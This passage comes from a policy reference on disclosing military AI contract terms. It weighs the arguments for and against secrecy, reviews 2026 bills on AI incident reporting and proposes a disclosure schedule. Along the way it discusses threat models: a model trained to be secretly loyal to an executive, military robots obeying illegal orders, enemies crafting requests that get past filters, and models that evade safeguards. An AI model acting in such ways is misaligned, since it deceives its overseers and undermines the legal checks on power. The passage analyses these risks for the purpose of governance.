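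If AI took over military work, a model's refusals would partly replace human refusals as a check on illegal orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, military robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but not told which comes first. In some circumstances, they would obey an illegal order. A legislator who had read the specification beforehand could have noticed the gap and asked for it to be closed. If only a few officials and executives had seen the specification, nobody with a reason to object would have known about the gap.

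Forethought wants rules against this in both the model specification and the contract between the company and the government. It wants the contract to limit how officials use AI and to require the company to take precautions. It considers contracts especially promising because they are a relatively practical way to spread influence between companies and governments, and could address a significant part of the risk.

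It asks AI developers to disclose:

- what their models can do, including models that they use only internally
- who is using AI, for what purposes and with how much computing power
- the model specifications, and how well the models follow them
- their safeguards against coups, and their own assessments of the risk

For military systems, Forethought accepts that the public should get redacted versions. It says the full versions should go to several groups that can check one another, including many of the developer's employees, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors. The auditors should have enough access to confirm that the information is accurate and each redaction is justified. By contrast, OpenAI said in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and Pentagon officials. OpenAI did not list legislators or outside auditors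 among the members.

Forethought's list has no separate entry for contract text, but the case for publishing it follows from the rest of the argument, because a secret modification can remove limits on government use that exist only in a secret contract.

The argument also applies to the companies. Forethought regards their executives as a serious threat, because a chief executive could have a model trained to be secretly loyal to them and then sell it to the military. That makes OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safeguards only partly reassuring, since a company could use it to interfere with a military system for its own ends. A reader concerned about concentrated power would therefore want to know how the contract limits the supplier as well as the Pentagon, such as whether anyone independent reviews its updates.

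The argument's main weakness is that it concerns AI much more capable than the models of April 2025, which Forethought thought too limited to help much with a coup. Models have improved greatly since then, but the contracts signed so far are mostly for software that assists staff, not robots that replace soldiers. A more modest version of the argument already applies to surveillance. Monitoring a large population used to take many analysts, any of whom might have objected or talked to a reporter, and a small office with a capable model needs fewer of them.

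#### Would officials simply ignore the terms?

One objection is that people willing to seize power would not let a contract stop them. They could break or replace its terms, or buy from a less strict company. The Israeli examples suggest that even ordinary governments do some of this. Unit 8200 reportedly broke Microsoft's published terms for years, and when Microsoft withdrew its services, the military planned to switch to another provider.

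Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections it proposes. It replies that some do not depend on the leader's consent, such as oversight by other parts of government or terms that a company enforces through technology. Others become harder to remove once they are well established and have been shown to do little harm to productivity. It also suggests that many leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, so protections that deny them one might keep them from trying.

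Outsiders would need to see the model-access terms, including where the model runs and who holds its weights, to judge whether a published limit would hold if officials tried to ignore it. A company that runs its own filters on its own servers can keep enforcing the limit. If the model is on a government machine, as Claude Gov was, the company has only the contract to rely on.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several companies, so that one company's secretly loyal model could not control everything. But a government with several suppliers can also give its most questionable work to the one with the weakest terms. Publishing all the contracts would not prevent this, but it would show legislators which supplier has the weakest terms.

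Publishing the terms also helps the people most likely to notice a breach. An engineer who sees a model tracking Americans can report it with more confidence if a public document forbids it, and an inspector general or a reporter can check the complaint against the same text. This works only if companies let their employees speak. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind who objected to Project Nimbus, helped force Google to back down over gagging former staff.

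## Which terms have good reasons to stay secret, and what rules have been proposed?

There are good reasons to keep some parts of a military AI contract secret, mainly those that cover where a model runs, what data it works on and how its filters are set. The reasons are much weaker for terms on permitted use, some of which OpenAI has published without evident harm. The bills before Congress in 2026 would probably make few such terms public, because the bills mostly concern what AI companies must tell the Pentagon.

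### The arguments for secrecy

#### Missions, capabilities and gaps

The most serious argument for secrecy is that an enemy can learn from a contract what a military can and cannot do. A task like translating intercepted calls in a particular dialect would show whom an agency was listening to. A request for software to find a certain type of submarine would suggest that the existing software could not. Even Toh and Ayoub, who want the Pentagon to disclose far more about its AI, concede that some information may be too sensitive to release, including anything that reveals intelligence sources and methods.

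The argument can also apply to usage restrictions. Militaries keep many rules of engagement secret because an enemy who knows when soldiers may fire can exploit that knowledge. Similarly, if an enemy knew that a contract barred a model from approving strikes on its own, it might send more drones at once than people could assess.

How well this works depends on how specific the restriction is. OpenAI's published limit on autonomous weapons refers to existing law and Pentagon policy, and the main policy is already public. An enemy who read the clause would not learn which weapons use the model, if any do. But a limit written for one operation, such as a ban on recommending strikes within a certain distance of hospitals, would show the enemy where to hide. That kind of limit is close to a rule of engagement and should stay secret.

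#### Combining scattered facts

Officials also argue that individually harmless facts can become dangerous in combination, which lawyers call the "mosaic" argument. The Supreme Court accepted a version of it in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), when it let the CIA withhold the names of research institutions because they might help someone identify individual researchers. With an AI contract, the place of work, the date of a modification and a jump in spending might together suggest that a military command was preparing an operation. AI strengthens this argument because a foreign intelligence service can now use it to search and compare millions of records with little effort.

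This argument could justify keeping almost anything secret, because almost any fact might help somebody. It is most convincing for facts that change with operations, such as locations, numbers of users and the timing of orders, and least convincing for standard terms. If the Pentagon gave every supplier the same lawful-use clause, as Emil Michael said he wanted, the clause would reveal nothing about any particular deployment.

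Officials sometimes act on this concern too late. Toh and Ayoub report that between 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon removed contracts for drone and satellite surveillance, and for an intelligence-sharing system, from public databases. A foreign intelligence service could have copied those records while they were online, so removing them mainly makes the contracts harder for the public to follow.

#### Known refusals and filter settings

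Someone who knows exactly how a filter works can write requests that get past it. An enemy could also exploit a model's refusals without using the model itself. If it learned that an American intelligence model stopped reading any document containing instructions for making nerve gas, it could paste such instructions into its own files. The model would then refuse to analyse those files if the Americans captured them.

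This is a strong reason to keep filter thresholds, trigger words and test prompts secret, but not to hide who controls the filters. Knowing that Google must adjust its filters at the government's request does not help anyone evade them. An attacker might try to bribe or impersonate the officials who can request a change, but the published term need only name the government, not the office or the people.

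Some weaknesses are dangerous to disclose only until someone fixes them. According to Toh and Ayoub, an Army memo of September 2025 described "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system built by Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and other contractors. The Army could not control what users could see or do, but said it "mitigated" the problems immediately. Publishing the memo before then could have helped an attacker, while publishing it later mostly informs the people who pay for the system.

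#### Trade secrets and prices

A frontier AI company sells similar products to thousands of customers, who could use a published unit price to negotiate discounts. Rivals could use it to underbid the company. A technical annex might also describe monitoring tools that took years to develop, or how the company runs a large model cheaply on a secure network.

These are good reasons to protect technical annexes and, for a time, unit prices. Total contract values are often public already, and GSA announces the percentage discounts that civilian agencies get. Unit prices become less sensitive as companies replace their models and change how they charge, so delaying their publication by a few years would prevent most of the harm.

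Usage restrictions are not trade secrets in the ordinary sense, because a competitor gains little from learning, for example, that OpenAI's contract limits the tracking of Americans. But companies can try to extend commercial confidentiality to how agencies use their products. Toh and Ayoub note that suppliers to police and intelligence agencies have used intellectual property law and confidentiality agreements to stop agencies from disclosing how their technology contributes to surveillance. FOIA's exemption for confidential business information makes this easier.

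#### Refusing to sell, or bargaining less frankly

Companies might leave the military market if selling to it came with too many conditions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, makes this argument against proposed limits on defence contractors' dividends and share buybacks. Its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) warns of "punitive strings attached" and says that some companies might have to leave defence work entirely. The same reasoning could apply to a rule requiring publication of AI contract terms, though the letter does not discuss one. The threat is also more credible from a frontier AI company than from a shipbuilder, because the AI company gets only a small share of its revenue from the Pentagon.

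The events of 2026 suggest that the companies are not so easily deterred. Eight of them agreed to work on the Pentagon's classified networks about two months after it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A disclosure rule that applied to every supplier would not put any of them at a disadvantage. They may have more to fear from unpredictable treatment than from disclosure. In October, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials told the D.C. Circuit that its ruling against Anthropic would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*. If suppliers could read each other's terms, they would know better which demands the Pentagon tolerates.

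The argument that secrecy allows frank bargaining is stronger. An official might privately accept a limit for one company but reject it if every other supplier could read it and ask for the same. Negotiators who expected publication might also settle the real terms in a phone call or a side letter, which would make the published contract less informative than a secret one would have been.

The risk to bargaining is a good reason to keep drafts secret, because both sides need to try out wording that they may later drop. It is a weaker reason to keep the signed text secret, because that text binds a public agency. To discourage side deals, a contract could state that unpublished terms on permitted use have no effect. Slovakia has a broader rule, under which an entire public contract has no effect unless it is published.

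Companies may also be less open about their failures if they expect the public to read about them. The Chamber wants Congress to extend a 2015 law that encourages companies to share information on cyber threats, and warns that defenders "could go dark" if it expires in December 2026. Similarly, an AI company that expected its incident reports to be made public might define "incident" as narrowly as it could. This is a reason for companies to report incidents to overseers confidentially, at least until the company has fixed the problem.

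### How far the arguments reach

The table sorts the main contract terms by how strongly each argument applies to them. The ratings are judgments based on the arguments above.

| Term | Reveals operations or gaps | Helps someone evade safeguards | Reveals trade secrets or prices | Hampers bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage restrictions | Only if specific to an operation | Hardly | No | Somewhat |
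| Lawful-use clause | No | No | No | Somewhat |
| Termination and suspension rights | Hardly | No | No | Somewhat |
| Who controls safeguards and sees records | Hardly | Slightly | Slightly | Somewhat |
| Exact model version | Somewhat | Yes, while in use | Hardly | No |
| Unit prices | Hardly | No | Yes, for a few years | Yes |
| Deployment sites and users | Yes | Slightly | No | No |
| Mission datasets | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
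| Filter settings | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No |

#### Terms that reveal little

OpenAI's disclosures are the best available test of whether publishing usage restrictions reveals military operations. The eight sentences it published in February and March 2026 come from an agreement for classified networks, but they don't mention a unit, location, mission or model version. The Pentagon has since expanded its use of OpenAI's models, which it would have been less likely to do if the company had exposed military secrets.

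The test is limited because OpenAI chose which sentences to publish. The government later blacked out other parts of the agreement, including the whole "System Oversight" section in the copy The Intercept received. Some of that section may deserve protection, for example if it describes where OpenAI's engineers work. But a sentence on whether OpenAI may read usage records would reveal no more about operations than the sentences already published.

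A lawful-use clause reveals even less to an enemy, because Hegseth announced in January 2026 that the Pentagon wants to use AI for any lawful purpose. If a contract's wording differs from that policy, the difference matters more to Congress and the public than to a foreign military.

The case for hiding termination rights is stronger. An enemy who knew that a company could stop its service at a day's notice might try to provoke a shutdown, perhaps by faking evidence of a breach. But the standard termination clauses in ordinary federal contracts are public, and officials have openly discussed the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic's models, which reveals more about the Pentagon's dependence on a supplier than a termination clause would. Plans for keeping operations going after a shutdown, such as which system would take over, should stay secret.

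#### Terms that reveal a lot

There is good reason to keep deployment sites secret, because an enemy can attack them. Someone who knew which building housed a command's AI servers could try to bomb it, cut its power or recruit its staff. A list of authorised users would show which units depended on the model.

A mission dataset can reveal even more. Labelled satellite images would show what the military was looking for and how well it could see it. If the Pentagon used the dataset to test models, a supplier with a copy could train its model to pass the test without making it better at the real work.

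How sensitive a model's version and location are depends on where the model is used. Los Alamos named both the OpenAI model and the supercomputer it runs on, apparently because it saw little danger in identifying a research machine. For a targeting system, the same information would let an enemy practice deceiving the model on a copy of it.

### What lawmakers and advocates have proposed

#### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

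In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill would give the defence secretary 180 days to issue rules on what AI contractors must report to the Pentagon. It would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions.

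The companies would have to report their security measures, who has access to their models' weights and training, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted actions. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours, and a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days.

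These reports would help the Pentagon check some of what the companies tell it. Heidy Khlaaf thought the Pentagon was poorly placed to do this. But the Pentagon already knows the terms of its own contracts, and the bill as described would not require it to share them, so outsiders would learn about usage restrictions only if the Pentagon chose to publish them.

Whether a deal meets the $100 million threshold also depends on how the Pentagon measures its value. Each of the four 2025 awards has a ceiling of $200 million, but the award records for OpenAI and Anthropic list a potential value of only about $2 million. Counting the ceiling would cover all four companies, while counting the amount in the award record would leave those two agreements far below the threshold. The May 2026 agreements have no published value.

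Vincent's article does not describe a specific penalty for failing to report, but a company that knowingly certified something false could still face prosecution under existing laws against false statements to the government. Insider-threat reporting may pass as part of the annual defence authorisation bill. Banks has said he worked on it as legislation in that bill, according to a summary of his interview in Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*.

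#### Gillibrand's earlier bill and a House amendment

Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill on 2 June, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. According to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, it sets similar deadlines for incident reports and would also require the defence secretary to notify the armed services committees within seven days. Congress would therefore hear about incidents that the Pentagon might prefer to handle alone. The Senate referred the bill to the Armed Services Committee, and PolicyRisk lists no cosponsors.

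Representative Ronny Jackson offered a much weaker version in the House. Under his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Pentagon would issue guidance on insider threats, but companies would not have to follow it. The Pentagon would then send the defence committees an unclassified report by July 2028, possibly with a classified annex.

#### The 2027 defence authorisation bill

The House and Senate versions of the annual defence authorisation bill for 2027 both contain provisions on AI and OTAs. The Senate version, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has a section headed "Other transaction authority reporting". If this section follows past reporting laws on OTAs, it will not make the agreements' text public. The House committee's *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark* lists an amendment to the law on OTAs.

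According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, its bill would put the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, with standards for human judgment and a list of prohibited uses. It would also create a central repository for incident reports. The review provision may be the most relevant even though it doesn't concern disclosure, because a ban in a statute is public and applies to every supplier, so outsiders would depend less on seeing each contract. The effect would depend on whether the list covered legal but intrusive surveillance, which the committee's summary does not specify.

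The Senate bill would also write some contract terms into law. The *Executive Summary of the FY 27 NDAA* from Senator Warren's office describes a provision that would stop contractors from using the Pentagon's information to train commercial products. It would also require competition for AI and cloud services. If it passed, the public would know one of the main data terms in every such contract without a FOIA request.

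Field (2026) explained in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that both versions would give the government broad default rights over the technical data that contractors deliver. Such rights normally let the government share data with other contractors for its own purposes, but not publish it. They could still help officials test a model without the supplier's permission. The Chamber objects that companies would have to prove with "clear and convincing evidence" that they deserved tighter protection.

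None of this was law by early November. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). An attempt to bring the Senate version to the floor failed despite a vote of 50 to 46 in favour. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, and Federal News Network's *The terms that govern how companies bring innovation to government* (2026) indicated on 3 November that this work was about to begin.

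#### The Brennan Center and POGO

Toh and Ayoub, writing for the Brennan Center in March 2026, came closest to proposing that contract information be made public. They want national security agencies to publish unclassified summaries of their "high-impact" AI systems, links to the procurement records, and an account of how the agencies managed the risks. The links would help people find the right agreement, but the records usually omit its text.

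Their other proposals would mainly strengthen official oversight. They want the Pentagon to negotiate rights to the data it needs to audit commercial systems, and they want contractors to certify their costs to the government on more deals. They also support a bill by Senator Peter Welch that would require annual reports on the risks of military AI. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 has since set rules on vendor accountability and contracts, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. It bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but that wording doesn't cover surveillance that is authorized and lawful.

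POGO had eight priorities for the 2027 defence bill, including better cost information from contractors and stricter conflict-of-interest rules. By 18 September it saw notable progress on six in one or both versions of the bill. None of the eight is about publishing AI contract terms, although the conflict-of-interest rules could matter when companies advise the Pentagon on what to buy.

#### Employees and shareholders

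Employees can sometimes press a company to disclose more than the law requires, as Microsoft's staff did over its work for the Israeli military. In the February letter, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees complained that nobody knew where the other companies stood, which is also an argument for publishing terms.

Shareholders of listed companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent can propose resolutions asking for reports on military work. American companies can usually ignore the result, because most such votes are advisory. A resolution is also unlikely to pass where founders control most of the votes. These resolutions have not led any frontier AI company to publish a complete military contract.

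#### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who would receive the information | When | Penalty | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | The Pentagon | Every 90 days; incidents within 72 hours or seven days | None reported | Proposed in the Senate, October 2026 |
| Gillibrand's June bill | The Pentagon, then the armed services committees | Incidents within 72 hours or seven days; committees within seven days | None reported | Referred to committee, June 2026 |
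| Jackson amendment | The defence committees | By 1 July 2028 | None for companies | Offered in the House, June 2026 |
| Senate version of the defence bill | An incident repository; recipients of OTA reports depend on the final text | Depends on the final text | None described in the committee's AI summary | Awaiting agreement with the House, November 2026 |
| Brennan Center recommendations | The public, Congress and Pentagon auditors | Annual risk reports; no date for summaries | None proposed | Published March 2026 |
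| POGO recommendations | Mainly Congress and contracting officials | Varies | Varies | Progress on six of eight, September 2026 |
| Employee and shareholder demands | Staff, investors or the public | When the company agrees | Bad publicity or resignations | No complete military contract published |

None of these proposals clearly requires what Warren asked for in her letter, the full language of the Pentagon's agreements.

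### A model disclosure schedule

The schedule below is this reference's own synthesis, and no government or advocacy group has proposed it in this form. It is based on the assumption that a signed term should be public unless one of the arguments for secrecy applies to it strongly. "Overseers" means the relevant committees of Congress, GAO and the agency's inspector general.

| When | Term | Reason for the placement |
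|---|---|---|
| At signing | Parties, dates, agreement number, ceiling value and obligated amount, including the developer behind any reseller | Agencies already publish most of this for many contracts |
| At signing | General purpose and type of network | A category such as "intelligence analysis on secret networks" does not identify a mission |
| At signing | Usage restrictions, lawful-use clause, definitions and the dated version of any policy the contract relies on | OpenAI has published terms of this kind, and a missing definition can reverse their meaning |
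| At signing | Who holds the weights, who can change the safeguards, who sees usage records, and any demand for fewer refusals | These terms determine whether the restrictions can work, and do not show anyone how to evade a filter |
| At signing | Termination and suspension rights | Similar standard clauses are already public |
| After a delay | Exact model version, once it is out of use | An enemy can no longer rehearse against the deployed model |
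| After a delay | Unit prices, after two years | Most of their value to competitors will have gone |
| After a delay | Detailed tasks and results, once the work is finished and officials have removed current secrets | The public can then judge what it paid for |
| Overseers only | Deployment sites, authorised users and limits specific to an operation | An enemy could exploit them, but someone outside the chain of command should check them |
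| Overseers only | Refusal-rate targets, test results and incident reports | Overseers need the details to detect weak safeguards, and companies will report more candidly in private |
| Withhold | Filter settings, test questions, mission datasets and security designs | Each extra copy increases the risk of a leak |
| Withhold | Negotiating drafts | Both sides need room to try out wording |

"Withhold" means that nobody routinely receives a copy. An inspector general investigating a suspected breach could still examine the filter settings on the agency's premises. A draft might also have to be disclosed if the parties disputed what they had signed, as with OpenAI's "minimal refusal rates" clause.

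The public would learn that the Pentagon had ordered a model that refuses fewer requests, and for what general purpose, but not the target refusal rate. Overseers would get that rate and the requests used to measure it. They would need the requests because a company could otherwise meet a reassuring target by testing the model on easy questions.

For agreements covering classified networks, the parties should write the restrictions in an unclassified annex from the start, because redacting a document that mixes classified and unclassified text takes longer and makes officials more likely to black out too much. If an agency cannot disclose even that it is a customer, overseers should receive the whole agreement, and the company could publish its standard terms for such customers without naming them.

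Usage restrictions should be published for contracts of any value. A $1 order can give an agency the same model as a $200 million award, and OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command went unnoticed partly because it was small. To limit paperwork, an agency could publish its standard terms once and then only how each contract differs from them.

Every modification would follow the same schedule, but its number and date would always be public. An official could delay disclosing a term in the "at signing" group by giving the inspector general a written reason. The delay would lapse after a year unless the official renewed it, a limit borrowed from Toh and Ayoub's proposal for waivers of AI safeguards.

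The schedule also needs a penalty, which most of the proposals lack. Slovakia's rule that an unpublished contract has no effect would be risky for software that soldiers already rely on. A milder rule could stop the agency from committing more money to an agreement until it publishes the required terms, with a short exception for emergencies. The software would keep running in the meantime, and the supplier would have a financial reason to insist on publication.
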